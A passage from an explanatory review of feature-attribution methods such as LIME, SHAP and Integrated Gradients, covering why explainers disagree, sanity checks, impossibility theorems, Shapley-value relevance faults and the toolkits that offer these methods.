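| Full effect: the feature added after all the others | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Only the SHAP row adds up to the actual rise of 0.8. In this example, LIME's values approach the full effects as its kernel width shrinks, so LIME with a narrow kernel and SHAP would give different attributions for this reason alone.

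The gap can be much wider. Herbinger and colleagues use a model with the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. When both features equal 1, the full effect of x₁ is 3 and its SHAP share is 1.5. Its pure effect is 0 because the positive and negative cases cancel out, so someone who saw only pure effects would think x₁ didn't matter.

### Correlated features

Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show how interventional and conditional SHAP differ. The model uses only feature a, and in the data feature b is always a copy of a. Both are 0 or 1 equally often, and the input being explained has a = b = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so each method divides the difference of 0.5 between a and b.

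| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when b is known and a is missing. Interventional SHAP then draws a from random records regardless of b, so knowing b makes no difference. Conditional SHAP draws a only from records with b = 1, where a is also always 1. After averaging over both orders of adding the features, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to a and 0 to b, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each.

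### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued over the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP since at least 2019. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP conditionally and used the interventional calculation as a convenient approximation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treat the approximation as a mistake to correct. They warn that assuming independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to handle dependence.

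Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should use the approximation rather than the conditional definition it was meant to approximate. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, so to find the effect of one input, a person should set it to a value and leave the others alone. In the world, b = 1 is a reliable sign that a = 1, but typing 1 into the field for b does not change the field for a. The argument does not depend on a theory of how the features influence one another in the world. It also implies that estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

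Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They point out that, in a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores.

They also found a statistical problem. If every value in a record is unique, as can easily happen with precise measurements, then any single known feature identifies the record, and all the features get equal attributions. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be, and it's unclear where to set that threshold.

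An explanation also depends on which features it includes. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation anyway, it received some of the credit, and the features the model used received less.

The argument for conditional SHAP is that interventional SHAP relies on unrealistic records. In the copying example, interventional SHAP uses the model's output for a = 0 and b = 1, a combination that never occurs. Models that return a, b, or their average would behave identically on all real data, but interventional SHAP explains them as (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), respectively. Conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three. The central disagreement is whether these models should get different explanations. A programmer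 would probably say they should, but a person affected by the decisions might see no difference.

Frye and colleagues used synthetic data to test how much harm the unrealistic records do. Each record had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional SHAP failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most, because mixing records created new outliers. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors, but the researchers had defined the data's distribution and could sample from it directly, which would not be possible in practice.

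Chen and colleagues, including the two researchers who introduced SHAP, argue that its interventional and conditional versions suit different purposes. They call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

One experiment in favor of explanations that are faithful to the model used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by interventional and by conditional SHAP values, and up to ten were set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because a feature's interventional attribution in a linear model is the change in output that results from setting that feature to its average. Still, the example shows that applicants can't lower their predicted risk by changing a feature the model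 doesn't use.

One experiment supports explaining the data rather than the model. It used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The response was predicted with a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group and found more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, since the model itself is of no interest to them.

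An auditor looking for discrimination needs both answers, since a model that never reads an applicant's sex can still base decisions on it through other features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that users can see both parts. That seems better than choosing one version, although it still requires estimating the conditional part. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) found serious issues with both versions, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the debate as ongoing.

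### Noise between runs

Sampling noise is the one cause of disagreement that more computing can reduce. When KernelSHAP explains the model 3a + b, the only noise comes from its random choice of background records, because the model is a sum of separate parts. The attribution of a is three times the difference between its value, 1, and its average in the background. If a has a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 random records is typically off by about 0.2, so the attribution is off by about 0.6. Halving that error takes four times as many records. Features whose attributions differ by less than 0.6 can easily swap ranks between runs, as they did for many of the borrowers Hwang and colleagues studied.

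Correlation between features makes conditional SHAP estimates noisier. Chen and colleagues estimated conditional SHAP values 20 times for a linear model with three features. When the features were independent, all 20 estimates were identical. The estimates needed more samples to converge as the correlation grew stronger.

No number of samples will turn (3, 1) into (3, 5), however.

### Matching the settings first

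Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices: what a missing feature means, what the baseline is, which path the method follows from the baseline to the input, how it generates probes, and, for methods that pass a score backwards through a network, how each layer divides that score. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two explainers share these choices. Their protocol for investigating one has four steps:

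1. Check that both explainers explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Measure each explainer's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The first step reveals differences that are easy to miss. If 3a + b is the log-odds of a rejection, SHAP with a zero baseline gives (3, 5) for the log-odds but about (0.23, 0.27) for the probability, where b's attribution is only slightly larger than a's. The second step resolves the conflict between the two SHAP rows at the start of this section, since their baselines differ.

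This would prevent many false alarms with little effort. But the protocol doesn't determine which baseline to use, and a refused applicant with two conflicting explanations needs to know which one is appropriate.

The principle behind it is also slightly too strong. If a narrow and a wide neighbourhood give different slopes, the model must be nonlinear somewhere in the wider one, so the disagreement does reveal something about the model. Similarly, exact interventional and conditional SHAP can differ only if some features depend on each other. *XALIGN* treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model's behaviour, which is probably the more useful approach for someone debugging a model.

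### Regions where explainers agree

Herbinger and colleagues try to remove the causes of disagreement by dividing the data into groups. Their method, GRANITE, works like a decision tree, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the gap between two kinds of explanation. In the example with 3·x₁·x₂, it splits on x₂. Among records with x₂ = 1, the term is 3·x₁, so the pure, partial and full effects of x₁ are the same. A split can similarly separate correlated features, which brings conditional and interventional explanations closer together.

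In a test on hourly bicycle rentals in the Capital Bikeshare system, GRANITE split the data by working day and by hour. This revealed that rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, patterns that an average over all days had blurred. After three levels of splitting, which allow at most eight regions, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the type of model and the pair of explanations.

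The splits are useful because they show the user where a model changes its behaviour. However, the percentages come from a single dataset, and GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. If effects change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

Splitting the data also changes the baseline. GRANITE compares a Tuesday morning with other working-day hours instead of all hours, and this narrower comparison accounts for part of the agreement. In a region with only one record, the explainers would agree perfectly because every attribution would be zero. Herbinger and colleagues prevent this by limiting the levels of splitting and requiring at least 20 records in each region.

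### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

Some researchers combine several explanations into one. Averaging repeated runs of the same explainer reduces noise, but averaging different explanations can be misleading. The average of the SHAP values (3, 5) and (−3, 4) is (0, 4.5), which gives no importance to the feature with the largest weight. This is the same result as SHAP with a baseline of (1, 0.5), which neither explanation used. Averaging the slopes (3, 1) with the contributions (3, 5) gives (3, 3), which is neither a set of slopes nor a set of contributions.

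In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) changed the model instead. They trained neural networks with an extra penalty that grows as Gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions become less correlated. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two explainers ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in an example on electricity data, but still outperformed linear models.

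To check whether the explanations agreed only because they had become meaningless, the researchers added random features to the data and counted how often LIME placed at least one in its top five. On the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty, so LIME could still separate useful features from noise. The test didn't measure whether LIME ranked the useful features correctly.

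The penalty also made the networks closer to linear, but this alone doesn't explain the agreement. When the researchers made networks similarly linear with a different technique, agreement hardly improved. This may be because explainers can disagree even about a perfectly linear model. The toy model is perfectly linear, yet Gradient gives (3, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (3, 5).

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. A dishonest owner could try to use their training technique to make explainers agree on a harmless feature, which might make an audit harder. Other researchers have already trained a network to hide its dependence on sex from interventional SHAP.

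### Why agreement doesn't prove an explanation right

Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a zero baseline all give (3, 5) for the toy model. Their agreement is not extra evidence that the answer is right, because the three methods reduce to the same calculation on a linear model.

Explainers can also agree on something false. Han and colleagues point to wave-shaped models, the simplest of which is sin(πx). At x = 1, an explainer that switches the feature on and off evaluates the model only at x = 1 and x = 0, where the output is 0 both times. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion would then all give x an attribution of zero, although the output swings between −1 and 1 as x varies. The gradient at x = 1 is about −3.14, so in this case a gradient-based explainer would disagree with the other three and correctly show that the output depends on x.

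There is no single agreed standard for what a faithful explanation has to match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two standards. The first requires the model's internal computation to run through whatever the explanation names, and the second requires the model's score to drop when that is removed. A list of attributions doesn't show whether it is meant to meet either standard, so the same list can be faithful by one and not by the other.

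*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing definite about the model unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. Getting the same explanation from a second explainer doesn't establish either condition.

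## Tests and proofs of whether attributions describe the model

Even if a model's owner is honest and the user runs only one explainer, the attributions may reveal little about the model. Researchers have tested this by scrambling a model to see whether its explanations change, and by comparing attributions with known facts about the model. Others have proved limits on what anyone can infer from an attribution.

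### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They tested methods that produce saliency maps for image classifiers, and they scrambled the classifiers in two ways:

- They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, working from the output layer back to the input. In separate runs they randomised one layer at a time.
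- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than chance.

Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. But Guided Backprop, a version of Gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together, hardly changed either. With shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps looked different but still marked most of a handwritten digit as important.

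A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. They explained why this can happen in a network with a single layer of filters, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. Uniform areas all activate the same units, while edges activate different ones, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

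Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as randomisation began. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

Four of the same researchers had dropped the signs of the attributions in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), and found that randomizing the model's weights barely changed the Integrated Gradients maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the method of comparison had caused this result. About 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated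 Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. Any two maps of the same image therefore share hundreds of zeros, which pushes their rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what two random vectors multiplied by the same image would give. When they also kept the signs, it fell to zero.

### Objections to the scrambling test

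A map may also be the same for a trained and an untrained network because it is right about both. If an image contains one digit on a black background, a good map of the trained network highlights the digit, and the untrained network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one would respond to.

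In one task, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. They therefore knew which part of each image a successful network had to use. In their examples, Guided Backprop and plain Gradient highlighted the correct part equally well, and both methods' maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network.

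This shows that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on what the network learned, so it isn't simply an edge detector. But someone looking at its map of an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle still can't tell whether the network learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomized. They prove that random noise gets close to the best possible score on a common similarity measure, because two noisy maps do not resemble each other. A method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would therefore score very well. The ranking also favours Gradient, because its maps are noisy.

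They also found that randomising a layer may leave much of the network's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful explanation should stay similar. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, the scores for the 1,000 image classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how the network's score changed. Guided Backprop did much better than Gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the ranking from the scrambling test. Neither ranking is conclusive, since a partly blurred photograph is off-distribution, like the inputs used in other probes.

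The scrambling test is best for catching methods that fail completely. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the measures of fidelity.

### A theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

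People often assume that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the model's output, and that the model doesn't depend on a feature whose attribution is zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that made the second assumption. The study concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

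Bilodeau and colleagues proved that neither inference is safe for explainers that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

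To state the theorem, take an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as feature j moves within δ of its current value. For example, the output might rise, g⁽⁰⁾, or fall, g⁽¹⁾. Let 𝓕⁽⁰⁾ and 𝓕⁽¹⁾ be the sets of possible models with each behaviour. The user looks at the attributions Φ, calculated with baseline μ, and applies some rule h that gives the probability of answering "falling". Specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case success rates in the two sets:

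$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

For every complete and linear explainer and every rule h,

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

A user who ignores the attributions and randomly answers "falling" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination than random guessing.

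The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature must be able to take values beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline or background data must include some of those more distant values.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough. It has to include models that behave like g⁽⁰⁾ or g⁽¹⁾ near x and, further away, follow any continuous function made of two linear pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition if the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

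Linear models don't meet the second condition, and most explainers describe them correctly.

The proof uses the fact that completeness ties an attribution to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 5, the baseline is 0 and the user asks about values from 4 to 6. Completeness forces the attribution to be f(5) − f(0). Here are five models, each made by joining the points in the table with straight lines:

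| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | Behaviour from 4 to 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rises | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Falls | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Flat | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rises | 3 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Falls | 3 |

An attribution of 0, or any other number, is consistent with a model that rises, falls or stays flat between 4 and 6, because f(0) can be changed without affecting the model in that range. SHAP with background data replaces f(0) with an average over the background records, which can be changed in the same way. For a model with many features, the proof uses functions that depend on only one feature, so the other attributions are zero and don't help distinguish the three cases.

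Han and colleagues had proved that an explanation fitted in one neighbourhood can be badly wrong in some other neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the neighbourhood of the input itself. It limits what a user can learn from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later summaries describe a different result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

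The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule could still work for most models. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a single pair of models like A and B is enough to ruin them. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a. For some baselines, the sign of the attribution contradicted the slope of the curve for between a quarter and a half of the models, which is poor but still better than random guessing.

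### Three questions about real networks

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to three tasks. In each, the user wants to know what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same:

- **Local sensitivity:** does a very small change in the feature noticeably affect the output? The plain gradient answers this correctly if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods can't guarantee a correct answer.
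- **Recourse:** should an applicant raise or lower the feature to get a better result?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond at all to something that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

Attributions for a trained network might be more informative than the theorem guarantees, because a trained network isn't an arbitrary function. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test inputs, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the networks' outputs to get the correct answers for recourse and spurious features.

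SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but in many cases they also failed to beat guessing. On images, every method was near chance. The researchers suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at one point was a better guide to how the model behaved nearby.

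These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to tell people which way to change a feature. They are weaker evidence that SHAP is uninformative in general, because the test measured the effect of small changes near the input, while SHAP compares the input with the background data. For model E in the table, an attribution of 3 correctly describes how much higher the output is at 5 than at 0. The user's mistake is to read it as the effect of moving from 5 to 6. The experiments also covered only neural networks, so they don't show how TreeSHAP would perform on the tree models that many lenders use.

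### Asking the model directly

A user with a specific question about a model can often answer it by running the model on suitable inputs instead of using an explainer. For example, to check whether the output depends on a feature, the user can try random values of that feature and see whether the output ever changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Suppose that the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. If it differs from its usual value by ε somewhere in a range of length δ, the change can't be confined to a single point and has to cover a certain stretch of the range. They give the probability of finding it with n random values as

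$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the stretch covers a tenth of the range, 22 runs have a 90% chance of finding it. The check never gives a false positive, because changing a feature the model doesn't use never changes the output.

Checking several features together takes many more model runs. For a watermark covering ten pixels, a check using about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, under the researchers' assumptions about how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this wouldn't work for a whole photograph. The ten-pixel check still takes fewer runs than the 100,000 in the earlier KernelSHAP example, and its result comes with a guarantee.

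Like other probes, though, direct queries can be unrealistic records, which a dishonest owner might detect.

### Credit for irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a definition of feature relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

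Their smallest example has three yes-or-no features. It is easier to follow as a lender's rule. For a secured loan, the model looks only at the collateral, and for an unsecured loan it looks only at income:

| Secured loan | Good collateral | Good income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
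| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

The model refuses an applicant for a secured loan who has poor collateral and a good income. Her loan type and collateral guarantee the refusal, so her income is irrelevant by this definition. But if all eight rows are equally likely, her income gets a Shapley value of +1/8. The model accepts half of all rows and three quarters of those with good income, so income adds 1/4 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the feature orders. It also adds 1/4 when it comes after collateral but before loan type, which happens in a sixth of the orders. In all other orders it adds nothing, so the average is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

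The opposite error occurs for an applicant with a secured loan, good collateral and a good income, whom the model accepts. Her loan type is relevant because, together with the collateral, it guarantees acceptance. But its Shapley value is exactly zero, because learning the loan type raises the chance of acceptance in some feature orders and lowers it by the same amount in others.

These values are exact, so more sampling would not change them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with such faults exist for every larger number of features.

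### How often this happens

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. There are 65,534 of these functions, and each makes 16 predictions.

| Fault | Functions with at least one case | Predictions affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets some credit | 99.7% | 75% |
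| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The researchers emphasise the percentages of functions, which make the faults look common because one bad prediction out of 16 is enough for a function to count. The last column divides cases by predictions, which gives an upper limit on the share of predictions affected, since one prediction can contain several cases. By that measure, the most misleading fault, in which the top-ranked feature is irrelevant, affects fewer than one prediction in 600.

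Neither column shows how often SHAP misleads people in practice. The count gives every function equal weight, and most of them are patternless tables that nobody would use as a model. It also treats all combinations of features as equally likely.

The definition of relevance is also open to dispute. The refused applicant's income doesn't affect the decision on a secured loan, but it does determine whether she would be accepted for an unsecured one, and she would probably want to know that. SHAP gives income some credit because it compares her with applicants for both kinds of loan, which is sensible for some purposes. Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that Shapley values don't measure logical relevance. This matters because earlier advocates had promised that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get zero, though whether "influence" should mean logical relevance is a separate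 question.

Their criticism of the SHAP software is harder to answer. They compared the package's feature rankings with the exact Shapley rankings on six small datasets with yes-or-no features. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 predictions. Some of the disagreements may involve features with nearly equal Shapley values, but a user of the package could not tell which.

### Proposed repairs

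The same group of researchers no longer blames the Shapley rule itself. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, place the fault in v(S), the function that assigns a value to each set of known features. SHAP uses the model's average output. They propose basing v(S) on logical sufficiency instead, so that a set counts as 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the two applicants, this gives:

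| Applicant | Method | Loan type | Collateral | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | SHAP | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Refused | Sufficiency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Accepted | SHAP | 0 | +3/8 | +1/8 |
| Accepted | Sufficiency | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

A feature now gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) compares several functions of this kind and finds that some meet both Shapley's requirements and all the ones it proposes.

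The new values take more computation. Huang and Marques-Silva had pointed out that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is hard for some classes of model whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore offers a way to estimate the new values, with a tool called nuSHAP.

The new values also carry less information because they are never negative. They show which features settle a decision but not which ones counted in the applicant's favour. A guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur, so in a large neural network one strange record could stop a set of features from counting as sufficient.

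### Whether credit is the right kind of answer

In 2020, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues made a broader case against Shapley values. They argued that both the conditional and the interventional versions have mathematical problems, and that fixing these introduces new complications, such as the need to know how the features cause one another. They also questioned whether dividing credit among features serves the purposes people want explanations for. For example, it doesn't tell someone who was refused a loan why they were refused when a neighbour was accepted, or what they could change.

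A single number per feature can leave out how strongly the output responds to a change in that feature. For example, consider a model that outputs a × b, where the two features are independent and average zero. For an input of a = 100 and b = 0.1, the output is 10. If only one feature is known, the average output is still zero, so SHAP divides the 10 equally and gives each feature 5. It gives the same attributions when a = 2 and b = 5, although raising b by one unit adds 100 to the output in the first case and only 2 in the second.

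Supporters can reply that no single list of numbers could fully describe such a model, and that the equal split is a reasonable summary of a joint effect. This defence works for a developer who knows what the numbers mean, but less well for the applicant, who has only the list.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check an explainer is to use it on a model whose workings are known. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls this the White Box Check. Researchers train a readable model, apply the explainer as if they couldn't read the model, and compare the explanation with the model's actual rules.

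LIME did well on such a check in its original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse linear models and decision trees on product reviews, with at most ten words affecting any prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. But readable models are the easiest case, and an explainer that does well on them may still fail on a neural network. Results were much less favourable on the neural networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained.

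Researchers can extend the check to neural networks by engineering tasks, as Yona and Greenfeld did, so that they know what a successful network must have used. Some tests in the debate over conditional SHAP, such as the leukaemia experiment, worked in a similar way.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier. They trained one to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of its predictions rose from 12 to 25.

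The same students answered both times, so part of the change could come from taking a second look. But a rise from 12 to 25 out of 27 is large, and the explanation showed the true cause. The task also suited LIME because the flaw was a visible patch of the image, it affected many predictions, and nobody had tried to hide it.

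## Which toolkits offered these methods, and what they offer in 2026

People who run LIME or SHAP usually get them from a free software package or a cloud service. Six of the eight tools below were available before Slack and colleagues published their attack in 2020. Amazon and Microsoft launched the other two afterwards.

| Tool | Introduced | Main explainers |
|---|---|---|
| lime | 2016 | LIME |
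| shap | 2017 | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, versions for neural networks and linear models |
| IBM AI Explainability 360 | 2019 | LIME, SHAP, several of IBM's own methods |
| Microsoft InterpretML | 2019 | LIME, SHAP, plus models that people can read directly |
| Meta Captum | 2019 | Gradient methods, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI (at first called AI Explanations) | 2019 | Sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, XRAI |
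| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | 2020 | KernelSHAP |
| Microsoft Responsible AI dashboard | 2021 | TreeSHAP on an imitation of the model, several methods for text and images |

### The free packages

SHAP is downloaded far more often than LIME or Captum. DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, recorded about 3.34 million weekly downloads of *shap* in April 2026. In May, it recorded about 113,000 a week for *lime* and about 108,000 for *captum*.

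Use of SHAP also seems to be growing. In spring 2025, ClickHouse's *shap* page showed 7.5 million downloads in a month, and a year later a leaderboard of Python packages showed 12.3 million in 30 days. The two sites may count downloads differently, and neither figure is a number of people, because automated systems often reinstall packages. The figure for *lime* also leaves out people who use Captum's own version of LIME.

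Volunteers actively maintain shap. SHAP's *Release notes* list new versions in March and May 2026, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, had version 0.54.1 by October 16. Much of the work is upkeep, such as supporting new Python versions, but some changes affect the attributions. A release in March 2025 corrected wrong SHAP values for some tree models used on data with missing values. Since May 2026, the software has logged a message when it uses only part of the user's background data. Python hides messages of that level by default, so many users will probably never see it. The notes from December 2023 to May 2026 list no defence against probe-detecting models.

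The lime package had its last release on June 26, 2020, before Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja published their modified LIME in 2021. Its developers haven't closed the project, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source repositories, recorded a change to the code in July 2024 and 124 open issues in 2025. DepScope gives lime 0 out of 25 for maintenance but rates it "safe to use" because it has no known security holes. The rating doesn't measure whether lime's explanations are right.

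Captum is a library for explaining neural networks written in PyTorch, a programming framework. The piwheels page for Captum dates version 0.1.0 to October 9, 2019, and version 0.9.0 to April 17, 2026. Captum's developers now release about one version a year. They have retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, and added tools for attributing a language model's output to parts of the prompt.

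IBM and Microsoft both packaged LIME and SHAP with alternatives. IBM's AI Explainability 360 includes methods that find typical examples or write short rules. Microsoft's InterpretML includes the explainable boosting machine, which learns one curve per feature, plus some for pairs of features, and adds them up. Users can look at the curves directly, so they don't need LIME or SHAP to explain this model.

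### The cloud services

Google launched its explanation service in November 2019 (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes three kinds of attribution. Sampled Shapley estimates Shapley values from a random selection of feature orders and works on any model. Integrated Gradients is for neural networks. XRAI, which is for photographs, runs Integrated Gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one, cuts the image into small regions, and ranks the regions by their attribution relative to their size.

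The service also offers example-based explanations, which return the training examples most similar to the input instead of attributions. Similarity is measured using the network's internal representations. In Google's illustration, a model misclassifies the silhouette of a bird as a plane, and the most similar training images are all silhouettes of planes. This shows the developer that the model needs more training images of birds in silhouette.

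According to Hardt and colleagues, Amazon launched Clarify in December 2020, the same year as the manipulation result. It combines KernelSHAP with bias measures that compare a model's results across groups.

According to Microsoft, its Responsible AI dashboard explains models for tabular data by training a second model, made of decision trees, to imitate the customer's model. It then runs TreeSHAP on the second model instead of the customer's.

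Training the imitation only on decisions about real records requires no probes, which could make the 2020 attack harder, although Microsoft doesn't mention this benefit. But the explanation then describes the imitation rather than the original model, and Rawal and colleagues found that almost equally accurate imitations can have different explanations. If two features are closely correlated, the imitation may also use the permitted one where the original uses the forbidden one.

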